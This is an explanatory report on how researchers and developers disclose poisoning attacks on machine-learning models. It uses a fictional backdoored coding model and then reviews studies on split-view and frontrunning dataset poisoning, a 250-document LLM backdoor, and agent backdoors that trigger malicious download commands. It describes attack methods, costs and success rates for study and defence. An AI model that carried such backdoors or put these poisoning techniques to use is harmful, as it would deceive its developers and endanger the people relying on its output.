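# How AI developers and researchers share information about poisoning attacks

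## What poisoning attacks are, and why warnings about them are hard to pass on

A poisoning attack deliberately corrupts the data or weights that determine a machine-learning model's behaviour. The attacker may want the model to get worse at everything, or to misbehave only in one chosen situation. Developers, academics, security firms and governments each hold some of the knowledge about these attacks, such as a weakness in a popular dataset, a doctored model on a download site, or a new technique that needs few resources. How they share it matters because the people who discover a poisoning problem often can't repair it themselves.

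Software security has an established routine for passing on warnings, but it fits poisoned models badly, mostly because of how models acquire their behavior.

### Training data, weights and triggers

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that runs them. The developer, meaning an organisation that trains or fine-tunes a model, starts with arbitrary weights and feeds in an enormous quantity of text, called the training data. An algorithm adjusts the weights little by little until the model predicts the text well. This long and expensive stage is called pretraining, and much of its text comes from the web. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter round of training on a smaller, chosen dataset. It turns the general model into, say, an assistant or a tool for summarising medical notes. A model is open-weight if the developer publishes its weights, so that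 anyone can download and alter them, including by fine-tuning.

Anyone who controls some of the training data therefore has some control over the model's behaviour. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the attacks by what the attacker wants. Untargeted attacks lower a model's performance across the board. Targeted attacks produce a particular error on particular inputs. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a phrase, a pattern of pixels or anything else the attacker picked. Large networks suit backdoors because they can memorise a few odd samples without getting noticeably worse at ordinary ones. The malicious behaviour can then stay inactive throughout testing, and the model will score normally on the usual benchmarks.

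Poison can enter at four places:

- Web pages that a developer collects for pretraining. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the volume makes it impractical to check every sample, and the attacker may not need many: Anthropic and its research partners planted a simple backdoor with about 250 documents.
- Fine-tuning data, which may come from an open dataset, a contractor or the users of an earlier version.
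- Model files that people download from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face. Here the attacker has already done the training, or tampered with the weights directly, and the victim receives a finished product.
- Documents or memory that a deployed system reads while it works, such as a company wiki, search results or an assistant's notes on earlier conversations. The weights stay clean in this case, so deleting the planted text cures the problem, provided that somebody finds it. None of the other three has so cheap a cure.

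### How an ordinary software bug becomes public

Take a bug in a web server that lets an outsider read other people's passwords. The standard way to handle it is coordinated disclosure: the finder privately tells those who can fix the flaw, and everyone publishes after an agreed delay. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* sets out the roles and phases. (CERT/CC is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles such cases; CVD stands for coordinated vulnerability disclosure.) In outline the process runs like this:

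1. A finder discovers the bug and writes a report that lets someone else reproduce it.
2. The finder sends the report privately to the vendor, the organisation that makes or maintains the server.
3. If the vendor does not answer, or if several vendors ship the same faulty code, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can step in and pass the report to all of them.
4. The parties keep an embargo, an agreed period during which nobody outside the group learns of the bug.
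5. The vendor confirms the report, ranks it against other work, and writes and tests a patch.
6. The parties publish an advisory, which names the affected versions and the patch. It normally carries a CVE number, the identifier that a public numbering system gives to each known software vulnerability.
7. The organisations that run the server install the patch.

Small volunteer projects can follow the same routine. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* lists what they need to set up beforehand, including a place to receive reports, a way to develop patches in private, an embargo list and a contact who can issue a CVE number.

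*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) explains that commercial scanning products identify which version of which program a machine runs and look up the matching CVE entries. The US National Vulnerability Database accepts only entries that have a CVE number, and when federal security rules require agencies to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, people usually understand "known" to mean "in that database". The CVE number therefore helps warn people who run the web server about the bug, without its finder having to work out who they are.

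The embargo makes sense because it ends with a patch. CERT/CC warns that telling the public about a problem without a specific remedy can give attackers the advantage until one is available. The secret is also more likely to leak the more parties know it and the longer they wait.

### A poisoned model put through the same steps

Suppose a fictional company, Alder, publishes an open-weight model for writing code. Before Alder trained the model, somebody planted text on some web pages, and a volunteer project copied those pages into a public dataset, which Alder used for pretraining. Now, whenever a request contains a certain rare phrase, the model writes login code that skips the password check. It handles all other requests well. Thousands of people have downloaded the model, and some have fine-tuned it. A hospital's programmers maintain a patient website with a tool that uses one of the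 fine-tuned versions. A doctoral student then discovers the phrase by accident.

She can show that the phrase produces bad code, but probably not why. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, observe that security-relevant behaviour in an AI system may stem from polluted data, reused weights or the training code, and that proving the exact cause may be impossible. Even finding a suspicious document in the dataset would not prove that it did the damage. By contrast, a web-server bug sits in certain lines of code, which the vendor can look at.

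It is also unclear whom to tell. Alder is the obvious candidate, but the poison is in the volunteers' dataset, the hub hosts the file, and the maker of the hospital's tool has since changed the weights. Each can fix part of the problem and plausibly regard the rest as someone else's job. Bieringer and colleagues cite research in which organisations assumed that security was another team's responsibility. A coordinator could help. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, CERT/CC's experts and an AI security response team review flaw reports submitted through a shared form and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. But a coordinator has to know who is affected. Spring and colleagues, several of them from CERT/CC, noted in 2020 that no list shows which products use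 which models or their derivatives, and that makers of proprietary products rarely reveal which model they use.

Suppose Alder does answer and accepts the report. It can block the phrase at the input, which protects users of its own service from this trigger but not from any others the attacker may have planted. To be confident of removing the behaviour, it would have to find the poisoned documents, remove them and retrain from a point before the model saw them. Poisoned documents are designed to be hard to find. Zhao and colleagues describe attacks whose samples keep their correct labels and blend in with honest data. CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University, concluded that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix the problem only partly, at significant expense or with a loss of performance, and that disclosures should therefore put mitigations ahead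 of patches. Bieringer and colleagues leave open how responsible disclosure should work when a fix may not exist. An embargo on Alder's backdoor would either last as long as it takes to retrain a large model or end with the flaw still in place.

A retrained model would help only those who switched to it. To switch, the tool's maker would have to repeat its own fine-tuning on the new model and test the result. It also can't easily tell whether it needs to. CSET notes that adapted models differ slightly, so a flaw in one may be absent from another built on the same base. Fine-tuning may have weakened the backdoor or left it intact, and the maker would have to try the trigger phrase to find out.

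The student's hardest decision is whether to publish the phrase. People with a copy of the model need it to check their copy, but anyone who can slip a few words into a programmer's request could use it to obtain code without a password check from every copy still in use. Explaining how the text reached the dataset would also teach imitators. CSET leans towards openness. It recommends that disclosures make a greater effort to supply working demonstrations, partly because users of tailored models have few other ways to test them, and it adds that laboratory attacks on machine learning tend to be brittle and often fail. That is less reassuring here, because an attacker designs a backdoor to fire reliably on its trigger, and the student has already watched this one fire. For reports that involve secret models or data, Bieringer and colleagues suggest a middle course, which is to identify the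 underlying mechanism and reproduce it on a second, public model so that other developers can test their own systems for the same weakness. The student cannot do this without knowing the mechanism, which she does not.

It is doubtful that her advisory would get a CVE number either. NVIDIA, the chip maker, argues that poisoned training data resembles a vulnerability but does not meet the CVE definition, and that in most cases the numbers belong to the frameworks and applications that load a model. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* describes the present scope in similar terms but criticises it, because covering vulnerabilities and leaving out malicious artefacts, "such as backdoored AI models or poisoned datasets", creates blind spots. Both companies sell products in this area. Spring and colleagues, working from the 2020 rules, thought a trained model was "fairly clearly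 a product" that could receive a number. (A later version, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), has been in force since 25 August 2026.) Spring and colleagues also found a possible precedent in CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Apple's Face ID that Apple fixed by improving its machine-learning models. But Apple made and shipped that model and could update the phones that ran it, whereas Alder cannot update the files that other people have downloaded. Without a number, no scanner will flag the hospital's tool, and even with one, a scanner would still have to recognise Alder's model inside a product under another name.

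Finally, people may never discover the harm. The backdoor does nothing until someone uses the phrase, and then the model writes a login page with a missing check, which looks like an ordinary programming mistake. An investigator who traced a break-in to that page would have no particular reason to suspect the coding model, let alone a web page that somebody edited before Alder trained it. CERT/CC describes disclosure as a process that ends when the participants have nothing left to do and nobody left to tell, but no one could say when that point had come for Alder's backdoor.

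Researchers disagree about how much of this condemns the old process. Bieringer and colleagues argue that adapting existing methods is "doomed to fail". Spring and colleagues thought some of the necessary changes were minor and others revolutionary. They pointed to medical devices, another field that started without working relations with the security community and has been building them unevenly. Much depends on what the warning is about. Alder's model has a name, a version and a file that the hub could take down immediately, so even an imperfect version of the old process would do some good. The case for starting afresh is far stronger when the warning is about a poisoning method that works on nearly any model, because there is either no vendor to notify or hundreds of them, and no sensible date for an embargo to end.

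CERT/CC met a version of this problem when it published a note, VU#425163, about attackers' ability to force errors from classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights. Spring and colleagues tried to score its severity on the usual ten-point scale and got 10.0, because the worst case for such a widely used algorithm includes a car crash. They did not believe the score and suspected the scale was at fault. They also could not settle who owned gradient descent. Academics who study such attacks tended to publish without warning anyone who built or used the affected systems, which Spring and colleagues call "zero notification". Academics are under pressure to publish quickly, and they have less to gain from waiting when no fix exists.

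### Sharing, reporting and response

Disclosure of a flaw is only one of the ways in which knowledge about poisoning moves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, separates three activities that people often run together. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief published in May, compares them on four points:

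| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Many ways | One way, typically from industry to an authority | Depends on the context |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
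| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

Alder would be sharing information if it told rival developers that the dataset contained planted text, whether or not anyone had been harmed yet. If an attacker had used the backdoor against the hospital and a law required Alder to notify an authority, that notification would be incident reporting. Taking the model offline, tracing the break-in and helping the hospital replace its login code would be incident response.

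The line between sharing and reporting is especially hard to draw for poisoning, because a backdoor can exist for years before anything happens. Bieringer and colleagues define a security incident as an occurrence that "actually or potentially" endangers a system. By that definition, Alder arguably has an incident as soon as the student finds the phrase. If an incident requires actual harm, loss or a broken policy, Alder instead has a flaw, which is a condition that lets an AI system break a safety, security or use policy, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The Frontier Model Forum would leave companies to share near-misses and early signs voluntarily when these fall below a reporting threshold. It argues that broad mandatory triggers would bury serious reports under trivial ones, and that companies will tell each other less if doing so obliges them to tell a regulator. The argument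 is reasonable, and it also suits the Forum's members, who would have to do the reporting. Voluntary sharing is worse for people outside the sharing group. If Alder never crosses the threshold, no authority has to be told about the backdoor, and the hospital may not hear about it either.

The nine real cases that follow range from two research findings to reporting laws. Where the information applies, each account covers who found the problem, whom they told first, what they held back, and how long it stayed private. It also covers what was fixed, if anything, and which people running an affected model or training on affected data never heard about the problem.

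## Ten web-scale datasets: a warning sent to every maintainer

Alder's trouble began when somebody planted text on web pages that a dataset project later copied. By 2023 researchers had published hundreds of papers on how poisoned data affects a model, and most assumed that the attacker could get the data into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider could do that. The nine authors worked at Google, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich, NVIDIA and Robust Intelligence, a security company. They studied ten image datasets and the downloadable copies of Wikipedia, concluded that a person with little money and no inside knowledge could have poisoned any of them, and warned the maintainers. They revised the paper for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024.

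This weakness avoided most of the problems that made Alder's backdoor hard to report. It lay in the way people distribute data, every dataset had a maintainer to write to, and a remedy already existed. Warnings about poisoning are rarely this similar to the report of the web-server bug.

### How a dataset can change after publication

A collection of several billion images takes up hundreds of terabytes, and its maintainer may have no right to redistribute the pictures. Many maintainers therefore publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each. LAION, a non-profit that publishes some of the largest lists, says in *Questions, answered* that it discarded the photos after processing them. Anyone who wants the images has to download them again, and LAION suggests using a free program called img2dataset.

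Nobody guarantees that an address still leads to the same picture. An attacker can exploit this by replacing the picture, which Carlini and colleagues call split-view poisoning because the user downloads something different from what the maintainer saw. The cheapest method is to buy expired domain names. When an owner stops paying for a domain, anyone can take it over and serve new images at the old addresses. The buyer can't alter the captions or add addresses to the list, but the list is public, so the buyer knows which parts of the web a developer will collect. Everyone who downloads the images afterwards gets the replacements.

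The researchers' other attack, frontrunning poisoning, needs only a few minutes of control. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but developers usually train on snapshots, which are complete copies of the encyclopedia. English Wikipedia produced one on the 1st and 20th of each month. The copying took nearly a day and went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could estimate when it would reach a given article and edit it just beforehand. The snapshot would keep the bad version permanently, even after volunteers repaired the live page.

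### What the attacks would have cost and reached

In May and August 2022 the researchers checked every domain in the ten lists to see which had expired, and then priced those for sale. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M. Older lists are generally more vulnerable because more of their domains have expired, but new lists can be vulnerable too. On 30 August 2022, the day COYO-700M was released, anyone could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Its maintainers had taken nearly a year to collect it, long enough for some of the earliest domains to expire.

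In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis had already planted a backdoor in a model that learns to match pictures with text by poisoning 300 of its 3 million training images, or 0.01%. Their attacker could also write the captions, which someone who only buys a domain cannot do. Carlini and colleagues therefore tested the weaker attacker on their own copy of LAION-400M. They chose suitable captions whose images were on domains costing under $1,000 in total, swapped the images, and trained a model on the result. With 1,000 swapped images per target, about 0.00025% of the dataset, the model mislabeled the chosen picture for six of ten targets. Another set of swaps, meant to make the explicit-content filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag harmless pictures, worked for nine of ten targets. These success rates are rough because they come from one training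 run with ten targets of each kind, but they show that an attacker can succeed without writing the captions.

This kind of attack affects only people who download the dataset after the attacker buys the domains, and some of the lists were years old. To see whether anyone still used them, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests for images. They received about 15 million requests a month, some from ordinary web crawlers and other visitors. To exclude those, they counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the images they now controlled, contacted all six domains, and made at least half of its requests for those images.

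By that count, poison on these domains would have reached over 800 downloads. The true number is probably higher, because the method misses anyone who spread a download over several machines. It also misses people who fetched only a subset, as most users of the billion-image lists do. The download rate is less certain, since Carlini and colleagues give the monitoring period as twelve months in one passage and six in another. In the talk *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, Carlini (2023) said that anyone who had downloaded one of these datasets in the previous six months had trusted him not to poison it.

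The researchers could usually predict when a Wikipedia article would be copied to within about half an hour, and they found that roughly a third of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. From this they estimated that malicious edits could have reached the snapshot in 6.5% of English articles. In the other languages they examined, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The timing is easier to predict for smaller Wikipedias because they take less time to copy and change less between snapshots. Multilingual datasets also rely on Wikipedia more heavily than English ones do.

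In practice, an attacker would have poisoned far less than 6.5%, because the estimate doesn't account for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing or its blocking of abusive IP addresses. But an attacker interested in one subject would need to poison only a handful of articles.

### Had anyone done it already?

Criminals had long bought lapsed domains to spread malware and to exploit the leftover reputation of defunct banks, so it was plausible that someone had already used the same method to poison training data. The researchers therefore searched for domains whose images and owner had both changed since the dataset came out.

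For CC-3M, a Google dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, the researchers had the original files to compare. Only one domain that hosted more than ten images had both features. Its new owner, a speculator, answered every image request with an advertisement. Using a stricter comparison that detects any change to a file, the researchers found two more candidates. Both domains' registrations had lapsed, but their owners had not changed, and the sites had only re-encoded their images.

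LAION-400M was harder to check because nobody had kept the original files, only a numerical summary of each image. By August 2022, about 183 million images had changed, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image. The researchers inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

This makes a large attack through bought domains unlikely for these two datasets, at least up to the time of the search. A small attack could have gone undetected if it used domains below the ten-image cut-off in CC-3M or domains outside the LAION sample. Someone who broke into a website, or who had owned it all along, would not have shown up as a change of owner. The researchers did not run the same search on the other eight datasets.

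### Precautions during the study

The researchers now controlled addresses that other people's downloads were requesting, and they took care not to affect the results. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, which downloading programs treat like any dead link. They put a notice on each domain's home page saying that the domain belonged to a research study, with a contact address and an offer to return it to its former owner, but nobody wrote in. The server stored visitors' internet addresses only in scrambled form, and the researchers promised in the notice to delete the logs when the study ended. An ethics board classed the work as exempt.

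The researchers were stricter with Wikipedia. They considered it unethical to vandalize pages and time the repairs, although this would have been the most accurate way to learn how long vandalism survives. Instead, they used the public record of 18 months of edits, which gave a somewhat less precise estimate.

The notice on the domains described a study of how far datasets "change over time" and did not mention poisoning, which was sensible while the maintainers had yet to act. The researchers also announced there that they would let the domains expire after the study. Three of the six domains per dataset hosted the most images of any for sale. Nobody else could use the domains while the researchers paid for them, but they would be for sale again once they expired.

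### The warning and the six that acted on it

Carlini and colleagues wrote to the maintainers of all ten datasets and recommended that they publish cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and even the smallest change to the file produces a different string. If the list includes a hash for each image, the user's program can compute the hash of whatever it downloads and throw away anything that fails to match. A bought domain is then useless to the attacker, provided that the maintainer computed the hash before the swap. (Signing a model file gives a similar assurance about a finished model.)

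Carlini and colleagues do not say when they sent these messages. They first checked domains in May 2022 and published in early 2023, so the warnings probably stayed private for months at most. The table combines their figures with what they reported about hashes after the disclosure. The last three rows list datasets that appeared only after the paper's first version.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Hashes of the images |
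|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | Added after the warning |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | Perceptual only |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | Added after the warning |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | Added after the warning |
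| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | Added after the warning |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | None |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | Present before the warning |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | Present before the warning |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | None |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | None |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | None |

Six adoptions out of ten is a good response, but all six came from two organisations. LAION publishes four of the datasets and Google the other two, and five of the nine authors worked at Google or Google DeepMind. Maintainers who do not know the people writing to them may not respond as well.

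Publishing hashes does little if download programs don't check them. FaceScrub and PubFig publish hashes, but neither has an official download program, and the researchers found that nearly all of the unofficial scripts don't check the hashes. The researchers therefore also changed img2dataset, which made about three quarters of the requests to their domains, so that it could check SHA-256 hashes, a current standard. They also posted their own backup list of hashes for the datasets whose original or nearly original images they had.

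It helped that few people had to agree. Romain Beaumont announced LAION's five-billion-image collection, which is made up of the three 2022 LAION lists in the table, in *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022). These were the largest lists, and he also wrote img2dataset, the program that most people used to download them.

The disclosure did not reach the people behind the 800 downloads. The researchers had only scrambled addresses for them and report no attempt to contact them. The researchers' own domains had sent these people nothing harmful, but they had no assurance about the thousands of other domains on the same lists. To learn of the risk, they would have had to come across the paper or a talk. Carlini presented the work to machine-learning researchers in *Practical poisoning of machine learning models*, at a 2023 ICLR conference workshop. A security audience heard about it that summer in the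 Black Hat talk *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023).

### Why many users leave the check off

Websites often resize, crop and recompress pictures. Each of these changes the file, so the hash no longer matches, although a person would see the same picture. Carlini and colleagues found that of the 3.3 million images originally in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. A user who keeps only images whose hashes match therefore discards 1.8 million available images, nearly all of them presumably harmless, and is left with a third of the original dataset.

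A perceptual hash, which stays the same or nearly the same when a picture changes slightly, would keep many more images. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. But an attacker can craft a poisoned image whose perceptual hash matches the original's, so these hashes protect better against accidental changes than against attacks. The surest remedy would be for maintainers to host the images themselves, but they publish lists of links instead because hosting raises storage, privacy and copyright problems.

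LAION made the check optional because, according to Carlini and colleagues, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". The *img2dataset* tool also makes it optional, and its October 2026 documentation on PyPI (the public index of Python software) lists hash verification as off by default. The program computes and stores a hash of each image it downloads, but compares that hash with the maintainer's only if the user asks. The documentation recommends the comparison to people who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the rejected images are still good.

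This choice is defensible for a single user, because the loss of data is certain and large, while nobody has documented an attack through a bought domain. It also means that the warning did more to give careful users new options than to change most users' behavior.

The conference reviewers accepted the paper for showing that such poisoning is practical, but objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing and so reveals no flaw in any established defence. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked those checks. They compared the attack to well-known attacks on websites that persist because programmers neglect known protections. The reviewers have a point about scientific novelty. For disclosure, though, it helped that the remedy already existed, because the maintainers could apply it at once.

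MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC are the strongest evidence for the paper's argument and most clearly show the limits of its warning. All three came out after the paper, when the attack and the defence were public, yet none included hashes. An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each for $1,000. The researchers had privately notified every maintainer they could identify, but had no way to notify people who had not yet built their datasets. A fix to a software product usually carries over into the next version, whereas each new dataset team started from scratch and would have had to know the literature.

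### LAION after the warning

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained 1,008 links to known or likely child sexual abuse material. LAION (2023) announced a safety review and withdrew the dataset. LAION (2024) later said that it had heard of the findings from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months. LAION protested that security practice is to inform the affected organisation first, which Carlini and colleagues had done.

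To clean the list, LAION used the hashes it had computed in March 2023 because of the poisoning study. It compared them with the hashes of known abuse images that child-protection organisations keep, and removed 2,236 links without having to open any of them. It published the cleaned list, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Anyone with an older copy can compare it with the new list and delete what LAION removed, but this does not change models that people have already trained.

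Two details limit how well these hashes protect against poisoning. First, LAION computed them about a year after it announced the dataset and had not kept the photos from the original processing. Unless it worked from an early copy, the hashes record what the web pages served in 2023, including any images swapped by then. Second, LAION describes them as MD5 hashes, whereas Carlini and colleagues reported SHA-256. People can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, which would help an attacker who controlled an image before LAION hashed it. MD5 still stops the attack in the study, where someone buys a domain later, because nobody has a practical way to make a new file match the hash of an existing picture.

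LAION was still offering the cleaned lists on Hugging Face in May 2026, and the English one had 1,781 downloads in the preceding month. The download page has no dataset card, where maintainers normally explain how to use the data, so a newcomer will not learn there that img2dataset leaves the check off. Users must share contact information before they can download. LAION introduced this requirement so that people would state their affiliation and accept that the links may lead to explicit material. LAION could also use the contact information to warn them directly about a later problem, which the researchers could not do for the 800 downloads.

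Copies of the original dataset remain a problem, though hubs can act on the ones they host. Hugging Face has replaced one copy with a notice, *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, that directs visitors to the cleaned version.

### Wikipedia and Common Crawl

Hashes don't help against frontrunning, because the bad edit is already in the snapshot that everyone downloads. Carlini and colleagues instead suggested two changes to the timing. One was for Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep a bad edit in place for the whole day. English Wikipedia's volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so a random order spread over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of articles. This calculation assumes that the attacker does not keep restoring the edit from new accounts.

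Alternatively, Wikimedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators made in the meantime. Moderators undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut surviving vandalism to a fifth. It would help least with neglected articles, languages that have few moderators, and edits that look correct to a human reader.

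Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. Neither the original paper by Carlini and colleagues nor its 2024 revision reports any change to the snapshots in response, and it is unclear whether Wikimedia has changed them since. In 2025 Wikimedia's public concern about automated copying was its cost, as bots accounted for 65% of its most expensive traffic. Some of these bots crawl the live pages, and a safer snapshot would not protect a developer who trains on text collected that way.

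Common Crawl, the free, petabyte-scale archive of web pages from which LAION built its lists, is even harder to protect. It has no moderators to correct a page and no trusted original to check against, and a legitimate website may rewrite a page completely between crawls. Carlini and colleagues could suggest only that developers trust an image-caption pair when it appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them, and they left the details to future work. Common Crawl was not among the ten datasets, and the paper does not report sending it a warning. It is also unclear whether Common Crawl has added any protection of its own as of 2026.

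## The 250-document study: publishing an attack that has no single fix

Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could get poisoned material into a training set, but not how much of it an attack on a large language model would require. Researchers had usually expressed that amount as a percentage of the training data. In one earlier experiment, the attacker controlled 0.1% of the pretraining text. If an attack required a fixed percentage, large models would be safer than small ones, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to plant proportionally more poisoned material.

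*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) challenged that assumption. It found that 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI). The weakness concerned pretraining in general, so no single maintainer or vendor could fix it. The researchers had to decide whether to publish an attack that nobody could fully defend against.

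### What the researchers trained and measured

Souly and colleagues trained language models from scratch at four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found makes good use of a fixed computing budget. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

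The study used a harmless backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained the trigger. Anthropic explains in its post about the study that the researchers could measure this directly during pretraining, but would have had to fine-tune the model first to reliably measure a backdoor that made it write vulnerable code.

The researchers gave each model 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so gibberish scores high. An increase of 50 meant visibly worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, while the text stayed normal without the trigger. With 100 documents, the attack failed. 250 was the smallest number that worked, but the researchers tried only three quantities, so a smaller number might also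 be enough.

An average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them had 420,000. The largest model was trained on 20 × 13 billion = 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of its training text. The table gives this share for each model size and the number of such documents an attacker would need to reach 0.1% of the text.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
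|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

To check whether the pattern depended on gibberish, the researchers resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They found the same when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests containing a trigger. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly when they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's public service.

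Souly and colleagues put the documents into the training data themselves and tested the gibberish backdoor before post-training (fine-tuning and any other training after pretraining), so they did not carry out an attack from start to finish. When they kept training the language-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. They left open whether the pattern holds above 13 billion parameters or for more harmful behaviour. Anthropic noted that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that corrupt code or bypass safety training than ones that produce gibberish.

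### What later experiments confirmed and limited

A year later, a group that included two of the same researchers tested a much more dangerous backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how they trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that type commands on a user's computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to issue a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. The researchers poisoned the pretraining text but none of the later training data.

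The backdoor survived, and when the trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. Capability tests on clean prompts did not reveal the backdoor. But Hu and colleagues had poisoned 0.1% of the text, or about 500,000 documents.

The smallest dose Hu and colleagues tried was 2,500 short documents, which together held about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250-document experiments. With that dose the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each. This was a single training run, and another run with twenty times as much poison reached only 0.8%, so the exact figures are unreliable. The agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor was still present, but an attacker could hardly have relied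 on it. They tested these small doses only with a rare string of symbols as the trigger. At the full dose that trigger worked on 10.5% of prompts, far fewer than the file path did, so a small dose might work more often with the file path.

So the 2026 results confirm that poison in pretraining can survive clean post-training, but they do not show that 250 documents can plant a reliable harmful backdoor. They also don't test whether the number of documents needed stays constant as datasets grow, because all three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The results suggest that larger models are more vulnerable. With the file path, the success rate rose from 13.1% on the smallest model to 51.9% on the middle one and 92.7% on the largest.

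Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the opposite after post-training. They trained five models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, on data poisoned to make them favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the lowest dose, again about 500,000 tokens for the largest model, that model's preference for the favoured company rose by 11.2 percentage points, but only 2.3 points remained after instruction tuning on clean data. Smaller models generally kept more of the bias.

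The conflict may come from the behaviour planted, the clean data used afterwards or the wording of the poison. Graf and colleagues wrote their poison as questions and answers, and Hu and colleagues found that mock conversations survived much less well than ordinary prose. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because even the mock conversations worked better on larger models in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Neither group tested a model close to the size of the leading commercial ones, so it would be premature to extend either trend that far.

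The rule about absolute numbers may not apply to every kind of poisoning either. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) studied untargeted damage and found that a model's general quality falls as the poisoned share of its training data rises. The paper did not test backdoors, so its result neither supports nor contradicts the 250 figure.

Graf and colleagues also estimated how hard it would be to get the documents into the training data. Of the web pages they sampled, 3.4% had comment sections. They simulated planting comments on stored copies of such pages, because posting on live sites could have harmed people, and then ran the pages through a public data-cleaning process. The text extractor kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000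 pages to get 250 into the data. They give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

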